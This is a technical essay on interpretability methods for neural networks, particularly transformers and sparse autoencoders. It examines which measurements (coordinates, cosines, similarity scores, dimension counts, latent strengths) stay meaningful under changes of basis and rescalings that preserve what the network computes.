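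The stream also has no natural unit. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that RMSNorm gives the same output when all its inputs double. Doubling the initial token vectors and everything the layers write therefore doubles the whole stream without changing what any layer reads, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero.

### Changing basis inside attention heads

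An attention head computes a query vector q for the token that is receiving information and a key vector k for each token that might supply it. How much the first token attends to the second depends on the dot product q · k. If A is any invertible matrix, multiplying queries by A and keys by the inverse of its transpose changes nothing:

(Aq) · (A⁻ᵀk) = q · k

In the simplest case, doubling a head's queries and halving its keys leaves its attention scores unchanged. The head then moves information through two further matrices, W_V and W_O. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) note in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that only the product of these two matrices affects the output, so a second invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between them. Swapping the heads within a layer also leaves the output unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network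 Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists all three symmetries.

Many current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which marks a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in its queries and keys. The matrix A must be compatible with all of these rotations. According to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026), this leaves one rotation and one positive rescaling for each pair. For a head with 128 coordinates, the number of free parameters falls from 128², or 16,384, to 128. It falls further when several heads share one set of keys, because those heads must change together. By the formulas in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), a layer with 32 such heads has 524,288 free parameters without RoPE or shared keys, and 1,024 with RoPE and eight shared sets of keys. RoPE isn't applied to W_V and W_O,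 so it doesn't reduce their freedom.

Even with RoPE, lengths and angles among keys are not invariant, because each pair of coordinates can stretch by a different factor. The dot products q · k are invariant under all of these changes. Adding the same number to all of one query's dot products changes them but leaves its attention weights the same, so the weights depend only on the differences between those dot products.

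### A precedent from the study of generalization

Machine learning researchers had met this problem before, when trying to explain why trained networks do well on new data. One popular hypothesis was that they do best when training ends in a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely increase the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). In a sharp minimum, small changes increase the loss a lot.

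Two sets of weights can give a network the same behaviour but differ in how sharp the loss minimum is. For example, a network with one ReLU neuron has a positive input weight u and a positive output weight v, and is trained to output 1 when the input is 1, with a loss of (uv − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both reach zero loss and give the same output on every input. At any such minimum, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction is 2(u² + v²), which is 4 for the first pair and 200.02 for the second, making the second minimum about 50 times as sharp.

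Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that for any minimum with nonzero curvature in a ReLU network, there is another that computes the same function and has arbitrarily large curvature. They also showed that another measure of flatness, the volume of the surrounding low-loss region, is infinite for every minimum of a nonconstant network, so it can't distinguish between minima. They didn't dispute that minima which generalize well tend to be flatter. A measure that depends on arbitrary scales can still correlate with generalization across the weights that training usually produces, but it can't by itself explain why one function generalizes better than another.

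Kim extends the argument to pruning, which shrinks a model by removing parts of it. Some pruning methods rank the importance of attention heads by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights. Multiplying a head's queries by c and dividing its keys by c multiplies those gradients by 1/c and c respectively, and Kim proves that such rescalings can produce any ranking of the heads. In the most extreme of 14 tests, two versions of a sentiment classifier made identical predictions, but their rankings disagreed about four of the 22 heads to remove. After pruning, one version was 94.84% accurate and the other 50.92%, about the same as guessing.

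This can happen without anyone trying to mislead. Kim notes that compression software routinely rescales or rotates weights, sometimes just before a step that uses gradients. In the eight public models that Kim examined, balancing the paired weights required scaling factors of only 0.837 to 1.077, but rankings changed even under the mildest rescalings tested.

### Are these changes really admissible?

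All this assumes that a finding should survive changes that preserve the network's function. The argument for this is that two descriptions of the same function should yield the same measurement. Karasan applies the requirement only to measurements meant to describe the function or the input, not to those meant to describe a particular coordinate system. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, treat the architecture's own symmetries as the minimum. A claim about a model must survive those changes, and researchers may require it to survive others too. For example, if a developer releases a model in two files, one of them rotated for compression, a claim that holds for only one file describes that file and not the model.

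Interpretability researchers can object that they study mechanism as well as function. Two programs may sort every list identically while using different algorithms, and a measure that gave both the same value would be useless to someone studying the algorithms. If every function-preserving change were admissible, no claim about mechanism would be meaningful.

This is a good argument against admitting every such change, but the changes derived above form a much narrower class. The rescaled ReLU neuron makes the same contribution to the output on every input. A head with doubled queries and halved keys attends to the same tokens and passes on the same information. Each component has a counterpart that does the same job, so an account of the mechanism still holds once we translate its labels and units. The objection is a reason to admit only changes that preserve this correspondence.

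It can be difficult to decide which changes count as leaving a network's behaviour unchanged. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) notes that two sets of attention scores that differ by a constant give the same attention weights, but the queries and keys behind them don't necessarily represent the same computation. Beyond the architecture's symmetries, Bushnaq and colleagues would also ignore weight changes that preserve a network's outputs only on its training data, or only up to some level of noise. This could remove details unrelated to what the network learned. But two networks with the same outputs on the training data may differ on other inputs. The class of admissible changes would also depend on a noise cut-off, and Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of that cut-off an open problem.

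A more empirical objection is that training can make particular coordinates special even where the architecture doesn't. Large transformers often have a few residual-stream coordinates with values up to 20 times those of any other. If the coordinate system were arbitrary, a strong signal should spread over many coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point.

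To avoid relying on that threshold, the researchers also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. Kurtosis should be about 3 if features point in random directions. It was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the activations at random. They wanted to know whether the original axes were special, and kurtosis suits this question because it changes under rotation.

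Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the outliers. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove them. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, which suggested that rounding errors weren't responsible. Finally, they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between its residual stream and its layers. It learned as well as the original, but its outliers lined up with the coordinates used inside the layers rather than those of the stream. They suspected Adam, a standard training algorithm that adjusts its step size separately for each weight.

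Later experiments support this. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain gradient descent had no special coordinates. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept an Adam-like algorithm but computed its step sizes in rotated coordinates, which effectively eliminated the outliers. Adam does benefit from some features of the usual coordinates. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that it performs worse when the entire parameter space is rotated, though rotations within layers did less harm.

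The outliers also matter to the networks that have them. *BERT Busters* (2021) significantly disrupted several models by disabling a handful of these coordinates, which changed less than 0.0001% of the parameters. But this doesn't make the coordinate system part of the function. If we rotate the stream, the large component no longer lies along one axis, but removing it would still do the same damage. The finding that removing this direction breaks the model therefore holds under every rotation. The finding that one coordinate is far larger than the rest is true of the weights Adam produced, but only signed permutations preserve it.

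Training may also settle on an arbitrary coordinate system. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 25 small transformers with 13 fixed rotations built in, and they all reached the same quality. Two ordinary models trained from different random seeds held their concepts in nearly perpendicular sets of directions, even after Oskin aligned the directions from which the models read their predictions. Those prediction directions still provide a non-arbitrary reference because they rotate with the residual stream, which keeps the angle between an activation and a prediction direction the same under every rotation.

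Yao and colleagues sensibly accept that researchers can report the geometry of the particular weights that training produced, since it is a fact about the network they have. But they argue that if this geometry varies among equivalent networks, it is a property of the weights and the training procedure together, and researchers should show that it recurs across seeds and training runs before generalizing.

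Some rescalings preserve the function but require a different architecture. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, uses one to decide which measurements to trust. The study relies on a matrix J_ℓ that approximates how a change to the stream after layer ℓ affects the stream at the end. Suppose we multiply the stream after each layer by its own positive factor a_ℓ. Every layer normalizes the stream before reading it, so it can compute what it did before, and the final predictions stay the same. But J_ℓ is multiplied by a_final / a_ℓ, so Mazaheri concludes that its size can't support any claim about the model. In a check on Qwen3.5-9B, doubling the stream from layer 20 onwards changed no output score by more than 0.000014, while the average diagonal entry of J_ℓ at layer 19 exactly doubled.

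The factors must vary with depth, because a common factor cancels in the ratio. But a standard transformer layer only adds to the stream, which otherwise passes through unaltered. Doubling the stream at layer 20 would require multiplying what passes through by 2, and a standard transformer has no weight that could do this. Mazaheri concedes that the rescaled network has a different architecture, but maintains that the argument only requires it to compute the same function.

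That is enough for claims about the function. It is less convincing for claims about how an ordinary transformer works, because the fixed skip path is part of its mechanism. For example, suppose a paper states that the stream is three times as long at layer 20 as at layer 10. Every rotation and common rescaling that the architecture permits preserves the truth of this statement, but Mazaheri's rescaling does not. The paper should therefore say that the statement is about networks with a fixed skip path.

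### What each group of changes leaves intact

A group is a set of transformations that includes every combination of its members and a way to undo each one. Yao and colleagues judge the strength of a claim by the largest group under which it remains true. The table's top row covers ReLU neurons. From signed permutations down, each group contains the one above it, and each row's last column gives a kind of statement that the group above preserves but this one does not.

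| Group | Where it arises | Statement it leaves intact | Statement it can make false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reorderings, with a separate positive factor for each neuron | ReLU layers | "Some neuron is above zero on 4% of tokens" | "Some neuron is above 1 on 4% of tokens" |
| Signed permutations | Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains in place | "One coordinate is 20 times as large as any other" | "Coordinate 17 is positive on French text" |
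| All rotations | The same stream, gains absorbed | "These two activation vectors are 5 units apart" | "One coordinate is 20 times as large as any other" |
| Rotations with one common rescaling | The same stream, with no fixed unit | "These two directions are perpendicular" | "These two activation vectors are 5 units apart" |
| All invertible linear maps | Queries and keys without RoPE; values | "These activations span three dimensions" | "These two directions are perpendicular" |

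Which row applies depends on where researchers read the activations, even within one model. Changing the basis of a head's queries and keys does not affect the residual stream, so perpendicular directions in the stream stay perpendicular, but perpendicular keys in that head may not.

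## Which claims about directions, similarity and dimension survive a change of basis?

The activation vectors a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 1) have a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) of 0.71. The table shows this pair through three changes of coordinates.

| | Original | Rotated by 45° | Doubled | Second axis stretched tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The vectors a and b | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (0.71, 0.71), (0, 1.41) | (2, 0), (2, 2) | (1, 0), (1, 10) |
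| Second coordinate of b | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 10 |
| Distance from a to b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Can a linear probe separate them? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three changes are reversible, so none loses information. Each one alters the single coordinate, only the uneven stretch alters the cosine, and none affects linear separability. An RMSNorm residual stream permits only the first two, while an attention head's queries and keys also permit some uneven stretching.

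### What a linear probe can read

A linear probe with weights w gives an activation vector h the score w · h. If an invertible matrix A turns h into Ah, the weights A⁻ᵀw give the same score, by the same algebra that applies to queries and keys. For example, the weights (0, 1) score a as 0 and b as 1. After the tenfold stretch, the weights (0, 0.1) give the same scores. A property that is linearly decodable in one basis is therefore linearly decodable in every basis. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a theorem from *All or None* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models that assign the same probabilities to text or in none.

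Networks can hold information that no linear probe can read, so the claim isn't trivial. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. The claim does become trivial when there are at least as many dimensions as examples, because a probe can then usually fit any labels. Researchers therefore need to measure the probe's accuracy on new examples.

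Trained probes are also less invariant than the algebra implies, because most training procedures penalize large weights. After the stretch, the probe can use the second axis with a tenth of the weight, and so a hundredth of the penalty. A penalized probe therefore favours directions along which activations are large, and its accuracy can change with the basis. Yao and colleagues note that with the standard penalty, only changes of basis that preserve lengths leave the fit unchanged. Adjusting the penalty can offset a uniform rescaling, but not an uneven stretch.

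Probes and steering vectors also transform differently. Suppose a probe's weights and a steering vector are both (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. The steering vector is a difference between activations, so stretching the second coordinate by 10 turns it into (1, 10). The probe's weights become (1, 0.1), and the cosine falls to 0.20. In both bases, adding the steering vector raises the probe's score by 2. Every invertible map preserves that effect, but whether the two vectors point the same way depends on the metric, the rule for measuring lengths and angles. Yao and colleagues found that researchers routinely compare probes and steering vectors by cosine. That comparison can be legitimate where only rotations and uniform rescalings are possible, as in the residual stream.

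### When cosines are arbitrary

Rotation and uniform rescaling preserve cosines and principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. Uneven stretching can change both. If the variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the top component is the first axis, with 80% of the variance. Stretching the second axis tenfold raises its variance to 100, which makes it the top component, with 96%. The difference between the mean activations on French and English text does not depend on a metric, and it transforms along with the activations under any invertible linear map.

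Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that cosines can become arbitrary when a model permits stretching coordinates by different amounts. They studied matrix factorization, a method for recommender systems that gives each user and each item a vector and makes predictions from the dot products between them. Multiplying one coordinate of every user vector by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of every item vector by 10 leaves all predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between items.

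Regularization, the penalty on large values during training, determines whether training settles on one scaling. If the penalty applies to the product of the model's two learned matrices, all the permitted scalings are equally good. In the uncompressed version of the model, one of them gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly zero. If the penalty applies separately to the user vectors and the item vectors, the solution is unique up to rotation, and so the cosines are unique. However, engineers usually choose penalties to improve predictions, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting cosines best measure similarity in meaning. In their simulation of 1,000 items in five known clusters, three permitted scalings gave very different patterns of similarity.

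This rescaling is not a symmetry of a residual stream with RMSNorm. Matrix factorization uses a user's vector only in dot products with item vectors, so changing the item vectors can undo the stretch exactly. A transformer layer, however, first divides the stream by a multiple of its length, and an uneven stretch changes that length by a different factor for each token. In the example, a keeps its length of 1, but b goes from 1.41 to 10.05. Dividing the layer's weights on the second axis by 10 gives the correct result for a, but the result for b is about a seventh of its former size. No fixed set of weights can correct this for every token. Steck and colleagues' objection therefore doesn't apply to cosines between residual-stream activations in these models.

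The cosines between an attention head's keys can differ between two copies of a model with identical outputs. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding some of a head's stored keys according to these cosines, so it could discard different tokens in each copy. KeyDiff may still work well, but the cosines can't explain what the head computes.

The output layer has the same problem as matrix factorization. It scores each possible next token by a dot product between the final normalized activation and that token's vector, called its unembedding. The normalization multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, so we can multiply one gain by 10 and divide that coordinate of every unembedding by 10 without changing any score, as long as the model doesn't reuse the unembeddings as its input vectors. This rescaling can change the cosines between unembeddings, so they are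 partly arbitrary.

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) measured how much a change of basis alters cosines and nearest neighbours in two small image classifiers. Cain applied an invertible matrix to the activations before the final layer and its inverse to that layer's weights, which left every prediction unchanged. Cosines between activations changed by an average of 0.13 in a classifier of handwritten digits and 0.05 in a classifier of photographs. In both classifiers, images kept about eight of their ten nearest neighbours, an overlap of 0.72 when shared neighbours are divided by all distinct neighbours.

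### Choosing a metric on principle

If a model's function doesn't determine a metric, researchers can look for another reason to prefer one. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, choose one based on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They replace the ordinary dot product with a *causal inner product*, under which the directions of causally separable concepts are always perpendicular.

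Testing enough pairs of concepts to find such a product directly would be impractical. Park and colleagues instead assume that if we draw a token at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept tells us nothing about its value on a separable concept. This leads to a formula based on C, the covariance matrix of the unembeddings:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

It is equivalent to stretching the space until the unembeddings vary equally in every direction and taking ordinary dot products. The result is the same in every basis because the change in C cancels the change in the vectors. Suppose the unembeddings in the first example are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1 along both axes. The tenfold stretch raises the second variance to 100, and dividing the product of the second coordinates by 100 restores the cosine between a and b to 0.71.

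This solves the problem of invariance, but requiring separable concepts to be perpendicular still leaves d numbers undetermined in a space with d dimensions. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 for convenience and say they have no principle for picking a unique value. The covariance also depends on the sample of tokens, and the formula weights every token in the vocabulary equally, however rare.

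In a test on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, most pairs were nearly perpendicular under the causal product, while related concepts, such as different verb forms, had larger products. Surprisingly, the ordinary dot product also showed some of this structure. The causal product improved on it in some cases, such as separating word frequency from many unrelated concepts. The causal product also converts the direction that measures a concept into one that changes that concept. Adding the converted gender direction to the activation for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five.

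Golechha and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, cited by Yao and colleagues, that near-perpendicular directions are common in high-dimensional spaces and that equalizing the variances can itself produce them. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine between about -0.02 and 0.02. The small inner products between separable concepts are therefore weak evidence that the metric matches meaning. The steering results are better evidence, as are the larger inner products between related concepts, which chance wouldn't produce. But the steering tests don't show that this metric is the only one that would work, and Park and colleagues didn't extend the metric to activations in intermediate layers.

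### Comparing whole representations

Comparing two separately trained networks is harder, because coordinate 17 in one has no particular relation to coordinate 17 in the other. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for this purpose, compares relations between inputs instead. Researchers run the same inputs through both networks and store the activations as the rows of two matrices, X and Y, after subtracting each column's mean. The matrix XXᵀ then contains the dot product between every pair of inputs in one network, and YYᵀ contains the same for the other. CKA measures how well these two tables agree, on a scale from 0 to 1:

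CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Rotating X or Y leaves its table of dot products unchanged, and uniform rescaling cancels in the ratio, but uneven stretching changes the result. If X has two uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and Y is a copy of X with one coordinate stretched tenfold, their CKA is 0.71. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method whose result is unchanged by any invertible linear map, gives them a perfect score.

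Kornblith and colleagues argue against similarity measures that survive every invertible linear map. They prove that if a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, such a measure can't distinguish between any two sets of activations in which no input's activations are a linear combination of the others'. They add that training is sensitive to stretching, since gradient descent learns fastest along directions of high variance. Networks that start from different random weights also develop similar high-variance components, but such a measure ignores which components have high variance.

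"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the measures on ten image classifiers with the same architecture, checking whether each layer's closest match in another network was the corresponding layer. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, while five measures based on CCA did so between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time. CKA's advantage was much smaller for transformers, where every measure did reasonably well and one version of CCA was among the best.

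Whether a theory is true can also depend on the choice of invariance class. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, different AI models are converging on a shared representation. Yao and colleagues note that if "shared" allows for any invertible map, the hypothesis is almost automatically true for small samples, but if it requires distances between inputs to be the same in each model, models with different widths and tokenizers can hardly satisfy it. Most published tests use measures that, like CKA, ignore rotation and uniform rescaling.

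Invariance alone doesn't make a measure informative. A measure that gave every pair of networks a score of 1 would be invariant to every change of basis. CKA gives most weight to directions of high variance, which may not be the ones that most affect the network's output. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated directions, one with 1% of the other's variance. If the lower-variance direction is deleted, the CKA between the original and the edited activations is still 0.99995, even if the network's output depends entirely on the deleted direction.

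Karasan cites two studies of similarity measures. Ding and colleagues (2021) tested whether the measures are sensitive to changes that affect a network's function and insensitive to changes that don't. Hayne and colleagues (2024) found that common measures can track the information a linear probe could decode more closely than they track the information the network uses. A high CKA is therefore evidence that two networks arrange inputs similarly, but not that they use the same features.

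### Counting dimensions

An invertible linear map does not change the number of dimensions that a set of activations spans. But real activations usually have at least a little variance in every available direction, so this number is not very informative. Researchers instead count the directions whose variance exceeds a cut-off. If the cut-off is a fixed value such as 0.01, the count depends on the unit in which activations are measured. A cut-off of 1% of the largest variance gives the same count after rotation or uniform rescaling, but the count can change if some directions are stretched more than others.

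Parallel analysis, which dates from the 1960s, derives the cut-off from the data. For language models, researchers put the activations in a table, with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate, and subtract each column's mean. They compute the variance along each principal component, from largest to smallest. They then shuffle every column separately, which keeps each coordinate's values but leaves only chance correlations between coordinates. They repeat this many times and find, say, the 95th percentile of the largest component's variance across the shuffled tables, then of the second largest, and so on. Starting with the largest, they keep each real component whose variance exceeds the corresponding percentile, and stop at the first that doesn't.

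Karasan proved in August 2026 that the count depends on the basis. Rotation doesn't change the variances of the real data's principal components, but it does move variance from one coordinate to another. Shuffling preserves the variance of each coordinate, so the cut-offs computed from the shuffled data can change after a rotation.

Karasan's construction gives counts of 0 and 1 for the same data. If all the activations lie along one line with a variance of 9, the principal components have variances of 9, 0, 0 and so on in every rotated basis.

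- If the line coincides with the first coordinate axis, only one column contains nonzero numbers. Shuffling it changes nothing that matters, so the largest variance in every shuffled table is also 9. The real component doesn't exceed this, and the count is 0.
- If the line points along (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), three coordinates have variances of 4, 4 and 1. Shuffling breaks the correlations between them, so the largest shuffled variance falls towards 4. With at least 40 tokens, the 95th percentile is certain to be below 9, and the count is 1.

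The rotation between these two cases can leave the all-ones direction unchanged, so the example applies to both LayerNorm and RMSNorm models.

Karasan proved that no reference procedure that uses only the activations, including a more elaborate shuffle, can keep each coordinate's exact distribution of values, rotate along with the data and also remove correlations. A procedure that keeps the distribution along every axis in every rotated basis keeps it along every direction, which determines the whole dataset, including its correlations. The theorem requires the full set of rotations, so it applies only to RMSNorm models. One alternative is to generate reference data from a normal distribution with the same total variance, but this doesn't preserve the exact values.

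To see whether this matters in practice, Karasan tested a pipeline that checks whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The pipeline uses parallel analysis to select a subspace of the passage's activations. It then scores how much of the answer's activations lie in that subspace and accepts the passage if the score reaches a threshold.

The experiment covered five models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and three domains: financial filings, scientific papers and questions that require several documents. Each combination of model and domain had 50 test questions, each with one passage that contained the evidence and one that didn't. Karasan set the threshold using 20 other questions and left it unchanged while applying five function-preserving rotations to each model, which gave 75 comparisons.

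In the median comparison, rotation changed the component count for 79% of passages and the decision for 26%. The counts usually changed only slightly, by a median of 2 from a typical value of 39. The ranking of the two passages in each pair was more stable, reversing for 10% of questions.

Random variation in the shuffling doesn't explain these changes. When Karasan repeated the analysis on the four RMSNorm models with a new random seed and no rotation, none of the 1,200 decisions changed, and only 74 of the 1,200 counts did. A researcher who checked the pipeline only by changing the seed would have concluded that its decisions were stable. The problem also persisted under other settings. In a smaller test of 72 combinations of settings, including the number of shuffles, the percentile and the stopping rule, the median share of counts that changed under rotation stayed between 86% and 99%.

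However, the changed decisions can't all be attributed to the shuffled reference, because the pipeline also rescales every coordinate to equal variance before it counts components, and this step depends on the basis too. Karasan isolated the reference's effect by removing the rescaling, so that the variances of the real data were identical before and after rotation. The count still changed for 1,141 of 1,200 passages. This confirms that the shuffled reference makes the count depend on the basis, but it doesn't show how much each step contributed to the changed decisions.

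Karasan also built two scores from dot products between activations, which rotation can't change. One uses the smallest set of principal components that explains 90% of the variance, and the other gradually reduces the weight of smaller components. Neither changed by more than 0.0000001 under any rotation. Their median AUROCs were 0.697 and 0.712, compared with 0.703 for parallel analysis, so making the score invariant didn't visibly reduce accuracy. None of the three is a strong detector, though, and the model's own log-probability for the answer did nearly as well, at 0.689. This weak separation may partly explain why small shifts in the score reversed so many decisions.

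### One rotation between training runs

The rotations discussed so far relate copies of a single trained model. Two models trained from different random seeds might also differ mainly by a rotation. If so, tools built for one could work on the other. McCann tested this in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (May 2026) on nine separately trained versions of Pythia-70m, a language model whose residual stream has 512 dimensions.

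McCann trained an SAE on one version, used it to reconstruct the activations of the others, and measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean. Average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and was negative from the third layer onwards. For each pair of models, McCann then fitted a rotation at each layer to bring their activations on the same text as close together as possible. With this correction, the same SAE's explained variance was 0.85 to 0.99.

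The result is good evidence that an SAE can fail on a new model even if the model has the same features, because the SAE's directions may not match the new model's. It also means that raw cosines between directions from two training runs can't establish whether those directions represent the same thing.

But good reconstruction after a rotation doesn't show that the models share individual features. In a much smaller transformer trained on bracket sequences, McCann found that an SAE also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. An SAE can therefore reconstruct data well when only these statistics match. A more direct test is whether the same latents fire on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation between a latent's strengths on the two models' activations rose from at most 0.08 before rotation to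 between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of latents exceeded a correlation of 0.5. This suggests partial overlap, though we must also choose how similar two latents have to be to count as the same feature.

Another of McCann's results is difficult to reconcile with the explanation. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. Yet when McCann trained separate SAEs on the different versions and matched their latents *without* any rotation, the decoder directions had average cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 in the intermediate layers. If a random rotation separated the models, the best match for a direction among about 4,000 candidates in 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine below 0.2. McCann concludes that the decoders align while the encoders don't. But an SAE reconstructs activations by adding up decoder directions, so if the activations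 rotate, the decoder directions should too. It would be worth checking whether the SAEs began training from the same random weights, because latents that barely moved during training would then match regardless of what the models had learned.

The small transformer also gives a reason not to treat separately trained models as one network in different coordinates. McCann searched for the rotation and reordering of parts that best aligned the weights of pairs of these models. The largest remaining error was over 260 times the limit set in advance. McCann also used one model to predict how much damage removing each component would do to another. These predictions correlated with the measured damage at only 0.52 to 0.69.

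## What can be said about how strongly a sparse autoencoder latent is active?

An SAE has arbitrary units of its own, on top of those of the network it describes. As noted earlier, doubling a latent's strength aᵢ and halving its decoder direction dᵢ leaves the rebuilt activations unchanged. The same holds for any positive factor s in place of 2, because

(s aᵢ)(dᵢ / s) = aᵢdᵢ

A latent with strength 2 and direction (3, 4) contributes (6, 8), and so does a latent with strength 20 and direction (0.3, 0.4). The language model is the same in both cases, so no fact about it determines whether the strength is 2 or 20.

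### How training deals with the missing unit

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a baseline SAE that minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the strengths. The second term, called an L1 penalty, is meant to keep most latents inactive. But rescaling can make the penalty arbitrarily small without turning off any latents. For example, dividing every strength by 1,000 and multiplying every direction by 1,000 cuts the penalty to a thousandth of its size, while the reconstruction and the set of active latents stay the same.

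Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, describe two cures. One is to reset every decoder direction to length 1 after each training step. The other is to weight each strength by the length of its direction, so that the penalty becomes

λ(a₁‖d₁‖ + a₂‖d₂‖ + …)

Rescaling a latent no longer reduces the penalty, because s cancels in each term. But only unit-length directions fix the unit, so that a strength of 5 always contributes a vector of length 5. Under the weighted penalty, directions can have any length, so raw strengths stay in arbitrary units.

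A penalty can also avoid the problem if it does not depend on scale. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) divides the sum of a latent's absolute strengths across inputs by the square root of the sum of their squares. It then adjusts the result to run from 0, for a latent active on a single input, to 1, for a latent equally active on all of them. For strengths of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 3.0, the result is 0.34, and doubling all the strengths does not change it.

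Brzozowski and Chung also propose measuring a latent's quality by its alignment score, the dot product of its encoder weights and its decoder direction, wᵢ · dᵢ. Rescaling the latent doesn't change this score, because s again cancels. At a score of 1, adding one more copy of the latent's contribution to the activations raises the encoder's reading by exactly the latent's strength. In standard SAEs, many latents score close to 1 and many others close to 0. Higher scores correlate with a greater chance that another SAE finds the same direction (0.65) and, more weakly, with better automatic labels (0.32). Forcing every score to equal 1 reduced the share of dead latents from about 20% to nearly zero in SAEs with 4,096 latents. This constraint doesn't fix the unit, though, since a rescaled latent has the same score.

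### Which SAEs have this symmetry

To multiply a latent's strength by s, we multiply its encoder weights and bias by s. This works in a ReLU SAE for the same reason it works for a ReLU neuron. In a JumpReLU SAE, we also have to multiply the latent's threshold by s. For example, a latent with a strength of 3 and a threshold of 2 is active. Halving only its strength would switch it off, but halving the threshold as well keeps it on. Each latent has its own threshold, so we can still rescale latents separately.

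Rescaling latents separately can change a TopK SAE's reconstruction because the SAE ranks latents against each other. Suppose an SAE keeps only the strongest latent, and two latents have strengths of 3 and 2. Doubling the weaker one to 4 and halving the length of its decoder vector makes the SAE keep it instead of the other, which changes the reconstruction. The only rescaling guaranteed to preserve the reconstruction is to multiply every latent's strength by the same positive factor and divide every decoder vector by that factor.

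Even when two latents' activations share a unit, the more active latent may contribute less to the reconstruction. Suppose one latent is active at 3 and its direction has length 1, while another is active at 2 and its direction has length 5. Their contributions have lengths 3 and 10, but if TopK keeps only one of them, it discards the larger contribution. This can't happen if all directions have length 1, which *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) describes as standard practice.

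### The scale type of latent strength

A latent's strength is on a ratio scale, with a fixed zero point and a separate arbitrary unit for each latent. Adding 1 to a latent's strength on every input and subtracting its direction once from the constant part of the reconstruction would also leave the reconstruction unchanged. If an SAE allowed this change, strength would be on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius. But a ReLU's lowest output is 0, and no choice of encoder weights can raise it to 1 while keeping the rest of the latent's response, so the only change left is multiplication by a positive number.

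| Statement | What it needs to be meaningful |
| --- | --- |
| "Latent A is at zero on this token" | Nothing more |
| "Latent A is three times as strong here as there" | Nothing more |
| "Half of latent A's total strength falls on French text" | Nothing more |
| "Latent A is stronger than latent B on this token" | Strengths multiplied by decoder length |
| "The strengths on this token add up to 40" | The same, and a stated unit for the activations |
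| "The French latent is stronger in Gemma than in Llama" | Strengths multiplied by decoder length and divided by the typical length of each model's activations |

Multiplying a latent's strength by its decoder length gives the length of the vector it contributes. Templeton and colleagues define strength as this product. Switching to their definition can reverse the ranking of two latents. A latent with a strength of 6 and a decoder length of 0.5 contributes a vector of length 3, while one with a strength of 4 and a decoder length of 2 contributes a vector of length 8.

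These lengths share a unit, but adding them doesn't necessarily give the length of the combined contribution. Two contributions of length 3 have a combined length of 6 if they point the same way, about 4.2 if they are perpendicular, and 0 if they are opposite. A long contribution may also have little effect on the model's output, because later layers may barely respond to its direction.

Comparing contributions between models requires the last adjustment in the table, because a contribution has the same unit as the activations and the residual stream has no natural unit. Adding a vector of length 10 changes an activation of length 20 a lot but changes one of length 500 very little.

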